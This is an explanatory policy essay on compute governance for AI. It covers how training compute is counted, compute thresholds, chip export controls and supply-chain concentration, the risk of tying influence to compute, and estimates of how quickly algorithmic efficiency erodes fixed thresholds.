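# Compute as a lever for AI governance, and the arms-race risk of measuring influence by it

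## What compute is and the different ways governance can count it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems and, by extension, the chips that supply it. Compute governance means using control over compute, or information about it, to pursue policy goals for AI. Governments have tried making companies report very large training runs, stopping the sale of advanced chips to rival states, and buying chips for their own universities. Compute is a practical target for policy because chips are physical objects that officials can find, count and withhold, which is hard to do with an idea or a file.

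Once officials count compute, though, states and companies could also use the count to decide who gets a say over AI, which would give anyone who wants a say a reason to build more. How well the same measure can serve both to restrain AI and to decide who has influence over it depends partly on what people count. "Compute" covers at least two quantities, which are as different as speed and distance.

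### From chips to work done

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, explains that such chips far outperform the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers because most of the arithmetic in AI splits up well in this way. CSET's *AI Chips*, a 2020 report from a Georgetown University centre for security and technology, defines AI chips by their high efficiency on AI calculations, gained in exchange for low efficiency on others. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed for drawing images. Nvidia's GPUs are the usual reference point, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* lists Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as other prominent types.

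No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers connect thousands of them through fast networks into a cluster that works as one system. The cluster sits in a data centre, an industrial building that supplies electricity, cooling and network connections. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) write in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would draw more than 25 megawatts even before counting networking, storage and cooling.

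Engineers measure computing work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. The speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare FLOP to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. A chip's advertised FLOP/s is its peak speed, which it rarely sustains for long.

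An H100 chip has a nominal speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, a short and fairly coarse number format. Over the 86,400 seconds in a day, one chip at full speed does about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. A cluster of 20,000 would therefore need about 29 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, a figure that recurs in AI law. In practice, chips are idle some of the time while data arrives or other chips finish their work. If they averaged 40 percent of nominal speed, a figure chosen only for illustration, the same job would take about 73 days.

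The US government used both quantities in its 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take between 11 and 12 days to train a model with 10^26 operations. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a regulator who knows a cluster's specifications can judge whether it could train a given system, but not whether anyone has used it to do so.

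### Training and inference

Mechanically, a language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training produces the model by adjusting these numbers as the model processes text in pieces called tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference.

For language models there is a simple approximation for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

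where C is the total FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived it by counting. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per parameter. It must then trace the prediction error back through the model to find out how to adjust every parameter, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, so four more. The textbook chapter *Scaling Laws and Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) still teaches the same split. A hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and doubling either the parameters or the tokens would double the bill.

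The formula is accurate enough to tell whether a model is above or below a round-number threshold, but less reliable when the model is close to it. Kaplan and colleagues left out the extra computation needed to relate each token to the text before it, which was small for their passages of 1,024 tokens but grows when a model reads very long documents at once. Correct totals for the same model can also differ because, as Pistillo and colleagues found, there is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Most estimates cover only the final main training run and exclude earlier test runs and later refinement. The EU's AI Act counts all the compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data.

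Inference needs only the two forward operations per parameter, so a model's total inference compute matches its training compute once it has processed about three times as many tokens as it trained on (6ND divided by 2N is 3D). A widely used product can reach that point quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a single inference, so about a trillion inferences use as much compute as the training run.

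Whether training or inference takes more compute overall varies by company. Sastry and colleagues report an Amazon estimate that inference made up 90 percent of its cloud machine-learning workload, and a Google figure of 60 percent of machine-learning energy use in 2019 to 2021. Those numbers are old, and they describe companies with billions of everyday users. At Anthropic, one of the leading model developers, most spending on compute in 2025 went to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Newer systems also often generate long reasoning before an answer, which adds to the compute used for inference. A training run happens over a limited period, usually on one large machine, while inference can spread over many machines and continue for years, so a rule that counts only training compute misses most of what happens after release.

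### Why more compute has meant more capable models

More parameters let a model store more patterns, and more text gives it more patterns to learn. Both require more arithmetic. Extra compute also lets researchers run more experiments and find better methods. None of this guarantees a worthwhile improvement, so it is important to measure how much performance improves with compute.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and tracked the loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose over about eight orders of magnitude, as long as model size and data grew together. Returns diminished when only one grew. With their fitted exponent of 0.05, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 11 percent. But the trend was regular enough that developers could predict the result of a large run from small ones,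 and so justify paying for it.

The compute used to train notable models grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, according to the data Sastry and colleagues use. Over the same period, the computation a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so much of the growth came from spending on bigger clusters. Loss is still only a proxy for what people care about. It does not reliably predict when a model will manage a particular task, and better methods keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, so the link between compute and capability needs separate examination.

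### Adding up unlike chips

Counting becomes harder when the chips differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's nominal speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100. US export controls use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so without this multiplication a chip's score would depend heavily on which number format the seller chose to quote.

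Both measures depend on chip specifications, and analysts can choose which figures to use. *AI Sovereignty and National Power*, an unfinished supplement to a 2026 conference paper, credits each H100 with 4 petaFLOP/s. This is about twice the figure that Epoch AI uses, probably because Nvidia also advertises a higher speed for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. Switching to the higher figure would roughly double a country's total without adding any chips. Nominal speed also doesn't account for memory and the links between chips, both of which matter for inference. Epoch AI published a separate index for inference in November 2026. By that index, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while plain 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

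Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Cloud companies own practically all of that hardware, so a count by ownership would attribute almost no compute to OpenAI, even though it is one of the world's largest users of AI compute.

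### Three uses of a count

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin, such as reporting a model or testing it for dangerous abilities. Pistillo and colleagues want thresholds to be an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, not a judgment of the models themselves.

Governance can also use a count of compute to limit an actor. A compute cap limits how much compute someone may hold, or use in one training run, and export controls serve a similar purpose by withholding chips above a certain performance.

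Compute-weighted influence is any rule or habit that gives an actor more say, status or access the more compute it has. In its most explicit form, compute-weighted voting, states or companies would cast votes in proportion to their compute. This is hypothetical, since no government or research group appears to have formally proposed it, but it could be assembled from real practices and the voting rules of other bodies. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses an idea that is easy to confuse with it, digital "votes" and vetoes over risky training runs. Several parties would share control of a start switch for large amounts of compute, but the idea does not tie a party's vote to the number of chips it owns.

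Actors gain from a low count under a threshold or cap, and from a high count when it confers influence. In the first case, an actor has reason to hide chips, split up a training run or favour a narrow definition of training compute. Some will actually use less compute, which may be what the regulator wanted. In the second case, an actor has reason to buy more chips and report them generously. It can exploit the ambiguities described above by citing the faster of two advertised speeds, or by counting a rented fleet that both the owner and the renter claim. Inspectors enforcing a cap therefore look for concealed compute, while those auditing a claim to influence have to look for compute that is idle, double-counted or nonexistent.

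Companies already have something like an incentive to report more compute, even without a formal rule. OpenAI published its total capacity in gigawatts in 2025, and in a memo to investors it put Anthropic's at about three-quarters of its own. Epoch AI sensibly treats the estimate of Anthropic's capacity as possibly biased. One memo is weak evidence, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to impress investors, but it suggests that large compute figures carry status. In principle, a single declared figure could determine both an actor's duties and its influence, so exaggerating it would bring more of both. Whether that restrained anyone would depend on how they weighed the added duties against the added influence, and they would still have an incentive to build real capacity.

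### How compute became a policy lever

Hwang's *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was among the first works to treat hardware as a policy question in its own right. Hwang complained that official accounts, including a 2016 White House report, mentioned computing power only as something that had grown and made progress possible. He argued that it mattered more which chips suit training and which suit inference, where companies make them, and which states hold key positions in the supply chain. He ended by discussing hardware as a possible policy lever.

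Governments acted before the theory was complete. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In May 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft suggested compute thresholds for regulating advanced models, and the executive order followed that October.

In the February 2024 report that gave the field its framework, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and sixteen co-authors argued that authorities can use compute to see who is developing AI, to steer resources towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. They disagreed with each other about which specific measures were desirable. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged in their summary that readers might reasonably suspect a bias towards developers.

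The 2024 report focuses on how an authority could use compute as a lever. It argues that this is feasible because compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated. The report treats the influence that compute gives its holders mainly as a danger, in its warnings about the concentration of power.

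## Why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or talent

AI developers work with three technical inputs: data, compute, and algorithms, meaning the methods and code that turn data into a model. Skilled people put the three to work, and a trained model comes out. An authority that wants to influence AI before anyone releases a system needs a hold on at least one of these. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute offers the best hold. Their case runs roughly as follows:

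1. The most capable general-purpose models take very large amounts of compute to train, and serving them to many users takes more.
2. Some harms from such models could be too severe, or too hard to trace after release, for authorities to rely only on rules about how people use the finished product.
3. Authorities therefore need some influence over development, and they can get it by watching or controlling an input.
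4. Compute is easier to detect, withhold and measure than the other inputs, and it comes from a far more concentrated supply chain.
5. So where it makes sense to govern AI through its inputs, compute is the best one to use.

The case for governing compute depends on the kind of harm. For many everyday harms, such as those from a biased hiring tool, governments can apply ordinary law after the fact without tracking chips. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why this isn't always enough. A single copy of a trained model runs on relatively few chips, so nobody can reliably find every copy once its parameters have leaked. A small amount of use can also cause disproportionate harm, since someone who gets a pathogen design from one session can pass it to anyone. Governments already control some chemical precursors for similar reasons.

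Sastry and colleagues rate each input, and the trained model, on four properties. The ratings are their judgments, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

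### Detectability

When Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024, a leading AI cluster used up to dozens of megawatts of power, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. Its owner needed permits and a building that could cover several football fields. Projects have since become even more conspicuous, with OpenAI's Stargate data-centre programme planned to reach nearly seven gigawatts, according to an opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

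A dataset fits on ordinary storage drives, and a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, whom Sastry and colleagues quote, saw this as a reason to doubt that arms control could work for AI as it had for nuclear weapons, which are physical objects that inspectors can count. Compute governance in effect answers their doubt by regulating computing hardware, which inspectors can also count.

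Most large data centres, however, hold general-purpose hardware, and satellite images may not show which ones hold AI chips. An owner could also put a cluster underground or inside another industrial site, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Chips give off no radiation, so border officials can't detect them the way they detect uranium. If developers learn to split a training run efficiently across many small sites, each site will be harder to pick out.

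### Excludability

Two users can't use the same computing capacity at the same time, and whoever has the chip decides who uses it. As a last resort, the owner can disconnect the power. An owner who notices that a hacker has broken into a cluster can shut the hacker out, but can't take back a stolen copy of a model.

Algorithms are the hardest input to withhold. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Companies can keep data and models private, but they can't recall them after publication. States can refuse visas to researchers, though civil liberties rightly limit how far governments may control what people work on. Researchers can also withhold their own labour, as Google's employees threatened to do over Project Maven, a defence contract that the company then gave up.

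Denying people compute is much better at stopping them from training a model than from using one, because they can still get a model that somebody else has trained and published. Once chips are sold, the buyer physically holds them and decides whether they run, so the seller's government has to rely on law, inspection or controls inside the hardware.

### Quantifiability

Chips come in discrete units with published specifications, and cloud companies already count chip-hours to bill customers. Talent has no comparable unit. Citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary between fields. A regulator could count the tokens in a dataset, but a billion tokens of repetitive web text are worth less than a billion tokens of good mathematics.

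Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified". This is fair for counting identical chips, but chips are becoming less alike. GPUs and similar chips such as Google's TPU keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, so analysts track how fast data moves out of HBM as well as FLOP/s. Groq's processors hold data on the chip itself and use no HBM, so they score zero on that measure despite moving data much faster than a GPU. Etched has designed a chip with the operations of the transformer, the design behind most language models, wired into its circuits, so its peak speed would be a poor guide to its usefulness for any other kind of model.

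Well-tuned GPU workloads typically reach 35 to 50 percent of nominal speed and poorly tuned ones as little as 10 to 20 percent, so two owners of identical clusters can get very different amounts of useful work from them.

These problems mostly affect measures of hardware, such as H100-equivalents, TPP or a limit on a cluster's speed. A model's training compute, worked out from its parameters and tokens, means much the same thing whatever hardware the developer used, because a multiplication is the same calculation on any chip. The error in hardware measures is probably modest for now, because GPUs and similar chips still do most AI computation, but Nvidia's decision to license Groq's technology suggests that this may change.

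Instead of relying on peak speeds, regulators could time each type of chip on a set of standard tasks. That would be more accurate, but someone would have to choose the tasks, and every state or company with a large stock of chips would know which tasks favoured its own.

### A concentrated supply chain

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes all of them. These EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Chipmakers may be able to produce high-end chips without EUV, but significantly less efficiently.

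Fabrication turns the patterned silicon into working chips. In 2020 TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips for other firms, had about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Newer figures from the research firm TrendForce cover all contract chipmaking, including phone processors. TSMC's share of revenue rose from 64.4 percent in 2024 to 69.9 percent in 2025, according to Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026). It reached 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, when Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC had 5.4 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026).

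Memory is somewhat less concentrated. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 38 percent of revenue from DRAM, the main type of working memory, while SK hynix had 29 percent, Micron 21 and China's CXMT 9, according to Counterpoint Research figures reported in The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). CXMT's share had been 7 percent a quarter earlier, nearly double that of the year before, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). But its growth came largely from ordinary memory, and Counterpoint thinks its share could fall as the Korean companies begin to supply the newest HBM, the kind that AI chips need.

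Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit. TSMC also does much of this work. CEPA lists advanced packaging among the main bottlenecks, along with factories, memory and electricity.

Nvidia designs its chips and pays TSMC to make them. Around 2023 it had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs, but that figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so it overstates Nvidia's share of AI compute. Cloud companies then buy the chips and rent them out. In early 2024, a few of these companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, held most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model.

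A government that can direct these companies can reach nearly all advanced chips, and newcomers can't quickly provide an alternative supply because factories take years to build. Sastry and colleagues compare this concentration with that of the sensitive goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, each of which has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Data has no equivalent of ASML, since almost anyone can collect it. Frontier models come from a small number of developers largely because the compute is so expensive.

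Using this lever can also weaken it, because a country that loses access to chips has more reason to build its own supply chain, which analysts call decoupling. SMIC's share of the contract chipmaking market fell from 5.7 percent in 2024 to 5.3 percent in 2025, but this is weak evidence against decoupling. SMIC's revenue rose 16 percent that year in a market that grew faster, and a share of world revenue is a poor guide to what a state could make for its own use. The lever is also available mainly to the few governments with authority over these companies, and most other countries are subject to its use.

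### What governments could do with compute

Sastry and colleagues name three capacities that compute could strengthen: visibility (seeing who is developing AI), allocation (steering resources) and enforcement (upholding rules). An international chip registry could improve visibility. Manufacturers would give every AI chip a unique identifier, and makers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer to a shared ledger. Inspectors could then check chips' locations against the ledger. Because there are so few advanced factories, it would be hard to produce unregistered "ghost chips" in large numbers. The registry would show who holds compute, but not how they use it.

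Allocation can be as mild as subsidised computing for universities. A compute reserve would go much further. A government, or a group of them, would buy most or all leading chips at market price and decide how fast to release them. In one example, the reserve's managers judge that AI is moving somewhat too fast, so they let buyers have half of each order and hold the rest for at least six months. Because the reserve buys chips instead of capping production, companies would still have reason to build factories. But stored chips lose value as better ones appear, and the managers would control the pace of a whole technical field. Sastry and colleagues admit that society rarely gives policymakers such power.

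To help with enforcement, engineers could design chips that exchange data at full speed within a small approved group and only slowly with chips outside it. Buyers could then run many ordinary workloads but couldn't efficiently combine thousands of chips for a frontier training run. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) presents this as a more targeted alternative to refusing sales, though such chips did not exist when it was written. The restriction would stop working if developers found ways to train large models with much less communication between chips.

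### What is easy to deny is easy to monopolise

In *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) accepts this account of compute's properties but argues that they create a danger, because the holders of a resource that is easy to meter and deny will restrict access to it by default. The result is a "compute divide" between the few organisations with frontier-scale clusters and everyone else, including academic researchers, smaller firms and most of the world's population. The organisations with the compute also set the agenda for what people build and how they evaluate it.

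Garrido-Merchán proposes holding more compute in common. He draws on Elinor Ostrom, who showed that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems under their own rules, sometimes for centuries. The US National AI Research Resource, which pools computing and data for researchers, is a partial example. He rates public compute initiatives as strong on monitoring but weak on collective choice, meaning that the people who depend on them have little say in changing the rules.

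Another problem with the comparison to fisheries is that Ostrom studied resources from which it is hard to exclude people, which gives users a reason to reach agreements with one another. The owner of a cluster can refuse access, so a compute commons depends on the continued goodwill of whoever pays for it, unless the law gives its users firmer rights.

Sastry and colleagues share much of the worry. They warn that companies could capture the regulator and that centralised power can entrench inequality and suppress dissent. They also describe control over computation as fairly widely distributed, and fear that central regulation would change this. Yet they acknowledge in a footnote that the supply of AI chips and large data centres is extremely concentrated. The market shares above suggest that private companies already have the power to deny frontier-scale compute. If so, public rules could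 restrain that power instead of creating a new one.

Public control does not guarantee restraint, though. In CEPA's article, Elly Rostoum urges Washington to treat very large chip allocations much as it treats military basing rights or nuclear cooperation agreements. A government that took this advice would use the concentration of compute as a bargaining tool, and would have little reason to reduce it.

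### Privacy and commercial secrets

Monitoring compute could also expose private information and trade secrets. Computers handle people's health records, messages and politics, so a regulator who can inspect computation might learn a great deal about private lives. AI companies also have secrets, including how much compute went into a model. A rival who learned that figure would know how much it had to invest to catch up. A regulator who collected such information from every leading company would be an obvious target for spies, and employees who changed jobs could take some of it with them. These leaks could speed the spread of dangerous AI, which the monitoring was meant to slow.

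The main reply to the privacy objection is to monitor only very large users. Sastry and colleagues say that renting enough compute for a training run of 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million in 2024. Their stated assumptions, 30 percent of peak speed and $5.60 per chip-hour, give about $520 million; $100 million fits a training run the size of GPT-4's, which used a fifth of the compute. At either price, no ordinary consumer comes near 10^26 operations. A cloud company could also report the number of chips, the hours of use and how the chips are connected without opening the customer's files.

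This does much to protect individuals but less to protect commercial secrets, because the few companies above the limit are the ones whose secrets matter most, and chip-hours are part of what they want to hide. Sastry and colleagues hope that new techniques will let a company prove it followed a rule without revealing anything else, perhaps through a single yes-or-no signal. They say this still needs research, so for now a regulator would have to hold sensitive information and keep it safe.

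### Dangerous capability without large clusters

Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that compute governance fits a "Big Compute" picture of AI, in which powerful models are few, expensive and conspicuous. He contrasts this with "Proliferation", in which dangerous capabilities spread by other routes. Models may become small enough to fall below compute thresholds. Developers may also hide models, augment them after training, split the work across scattered hardware or publish the weights (the model's learned parameters). These routes reinforce one another, since a published model that runs on cheap hardware is also easier to modify in secret.

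Sastry and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that governing AI through compute has limits. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structure of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. Other researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. Monitoring large data centres would not have caught this, although Meta's original training run was large enough to notice.

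They reply that the most advanced general-purpose models will still tend to come first from the developers with the most compute, as long as scaling keeps improving models. Better methods lower the cost of developing any given ability over time, but they also help the developers with the biggest clusters. Governing those clusters would then give defenders time to use powerful models to prepare for similar abilities becoming cheap, for instance by strengthening cybersecurity and biosecurity.

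I find no such head start for a narrow biological model that is dangerous in its own right and never needed much compute.

Sastry and colleagues accept that other policies must deal with such models. Kembery calls the Big Compute picture empirically well-founded but wants to add rules on access to models, oversight of decentralised compute and better information security. They disagree more about how much of the danger will involve large clusters than about the properties of chips.

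### Safeguards

Sastry and colleagues recommend five limits on compute governance. Regulators should leave small-scale and non-AI computing alone, which would exempt nearly all chips. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of high-end chips in 2022 and roughly one in 400,000 chips of all kinds. Any monitoring should use methods that protect privacy. Regulators should impose controls in advance only for harms so large that nobody could pay for the damage afterwards, and should review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year.

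The last recommendation is to limit the regulator's powers by law. A statute could restrict what information officials may demand and which companies they may regulate. It could also provide for public consultation, whistleblower protection, independent inspectors and appeals to the courts. These protections depend on the institutions that enforce them. A government that ignores its own courts could keep the monitoring system and discard the limits, and states that share control of compute through a treaty would have to build most of these checks from scratch.

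## How closely compute tracks capability

Regulators usually measure compute to estimate what a model can do. A rule that gave the largest compute holders more say would presumably rest on the assumption that they build the most capable systems. Compute is a fairly good guide to capability among models built at about the same time with similar methods, but a much worse one across several years or between models trained or run in different ways.

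### Evidence that compute buys capability

The smooth scaling curves of 2020 plotted loss, a measure of a model's error in predicting the next token. Researchers measure ability on tasks with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or exercises. Leading models often approach the maximum score on a new benchmark within a year or two, so no single benchmark can track progress over the long run.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

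score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α reflects how widely the tasks in the benchmark vary in difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100 percent. A model scores 50 percent when C equals D. Fitting this formula to 1,324 scores gave every model a capability number, such as 1.60 for the first version of GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting.

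The fit uses no information about compute, so a link between compute and the resulting scores is real evidence that compute tracks capability. Capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount. The cleanest comparison is between models that one developer trained with the same methods and data but different amounts of compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three such families, all from Meta, with four models in each. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 to capability, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

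Twelve models from one company are weak evidence for the exact slope, and the slope for the newest family was much lower than for the other two. A single capability number also hides specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, do better on a coding benchmark and worse on a visual one than their overall number predicts. Still, there is little doubt that capability rises with compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that growth in compute contributed more to the improvement than better algorithms did.

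Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes performance, such as accuracy at predicting text, from capabilities, the tasks a model can do in the real world. Language models improved gradually at predicting text but learned three-digit addition rather abruptly. So a regulator who knows the size of a planned training run can probably estimate the model's overall performance, but not whether it will have a particular dangerous ability.

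### How fast the compute requirement falls

Researchers usually express the savings from better methods as a yearly factor. At 3x a year, a developer needs a third of the training compute that the same result took a year earlier. On the scale described above, the relationship is

C = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute in FLOP, k is the slope, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues puts Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives about 6x a year.

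Some estimates are lower and others higher. The 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 3x reduction per year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, estimates 16x to 60x. Epoch AI's review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10x, with the caveat that this number could easily change.

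| Estimate | What it covers | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.8–5.3x; 1.5–64x on later data |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability, without distilled models | 6x | 1–50x |
| MIRI, 2025 | Least compute that reaches a given level, 2023–2025 | 16x (median) or about 60x (weighted mean) | 2–200x around an overall guess of 20x |
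| Epoch AI | One author's judgment on all the evidence | 10x | 2–50x |

Part of the disagreement is about which stages of training to include. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Post-training comes afterwards and includes teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason through a problem before answering. The 3x figure covers only pre-training. Epoch AI cites estimates that a single post-training technique usually improves a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute would. Developers publish very little about their post-training compute, so nobody has a reliable yearly rate for post-training.

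Scher also measures a different rate, catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities falls. The 6x estimate covers progress at the frontier and excludes distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A company that is catching up can use distillation and knows that its goal is achievable, so catch-up should be faster than frontier progress. It is also the more relevant rate for anyone worried about dangerous capabilities spreading.

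Scher's method also has problems. For each level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them. No level had more than eight such models, and the estimated yearly reduction in compute ranged from 2x to about 30,000x. At one level, the line starts with xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less estimated compute, and Scher acknowledges that algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week.

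A commenter under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result was mostly due to Grok 3 and a large Llama model, both widely considered wasteful of compute. When Scher removed them, the weighted mean fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter withdrew the claim but still preferred the median.

The 6x estimate is also sensitive to the slope k. Using only the LLaMA 3.1 family gives 20x a year, and using only LLaMA 2 gives 4x. Developers also increasingly train for the benchmarks they are judged on, which would inflate any rate based on those benchmarks.

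Methods with different weaknesses still agree that the training compute needed for a given capability falls several times a year. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which works out to a fall of roughly 2x to 5x a year. For catching up with recent models, the 3x estimate is probably too low because it leaves out post-training. The 60x estimate depends too heavily on a few outliers to use for planning.

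### What three years do to a fixed number

Suppose that a capability needs a training run of 10^26 FLOP today. Three years of progress would divide the compute needed by 27 at 3x a year, by 216 at 6x a year, and by 4,096 at 16x a year. The last column below shows how many H100s could finish the run in 73 days, again assuming, for illustration, that chips average 40 percent of their nominal speed.

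| Yearly efficiency gain | FLOP needed after three years | H100s for a 73-day run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 20,000 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | 740 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | 93 |
| 16x | 2.4 × 10^22 | 5 |

At 3x, the developer still needs a cluster that a cloud company would notice. At 16x, a single server is enough, and no plausible monitoring system would pick it out. The published estimates don't show which case a regulator should plan for. In either case, a limit fixed at 10^26 stops covering the capability that prompted it. To keep covering that capability, lawmakers have to lower the limit and regulate many more developers.

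Compounding one rate for three years is crude, though, because it assumes that efficiency improves equally for runs of every size, and there is some evidence that it doesn't.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The 2024 estimate implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out where that gain came from. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and measured how much compute each improvement saved. Most saved less than a factor of two. The individual savings multiply to 21.7x, but a model with all of the improvements saved only 7.9x, so the improvements partly overlapped.

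The missing gains seem to come from improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The team extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute and could account for a total gain of 3,360x. They attribute 88 percent of it, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and amount of training text.

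If this is right, a developer with little compute has gained much less from a decade of research than the headline rates suggest. Some of the apparent progress comes from leading developers using more compute each year. The effect varies between methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports a 10- to 50-fold gain from the transformer at large scale, but no training gain from multi-query attention, a later refinement.

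Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at around 10^18 FLOP, but their conclusions are extrapolated to 10^23. The experiments also didn't test improvements in training data, which may matter more than algorithms. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar designs. If efficiency improved 10x a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, and it is hard to see how that could happen unless part of the gain came from data, which developers now filter, select and often generate with other models.

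Distillation is the extreme case. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. Kembery describes Microsoft's Phi models, which were trained partly on textbook-style questions written by GPT-3.5 and matched or beat models with about twice as many parameters. Distillation can copy an existing capability with little compute, but someone must first train the stronger model that supplies the data. Compute counts for distilled models are misleading in that they usually leave out that earlier training.

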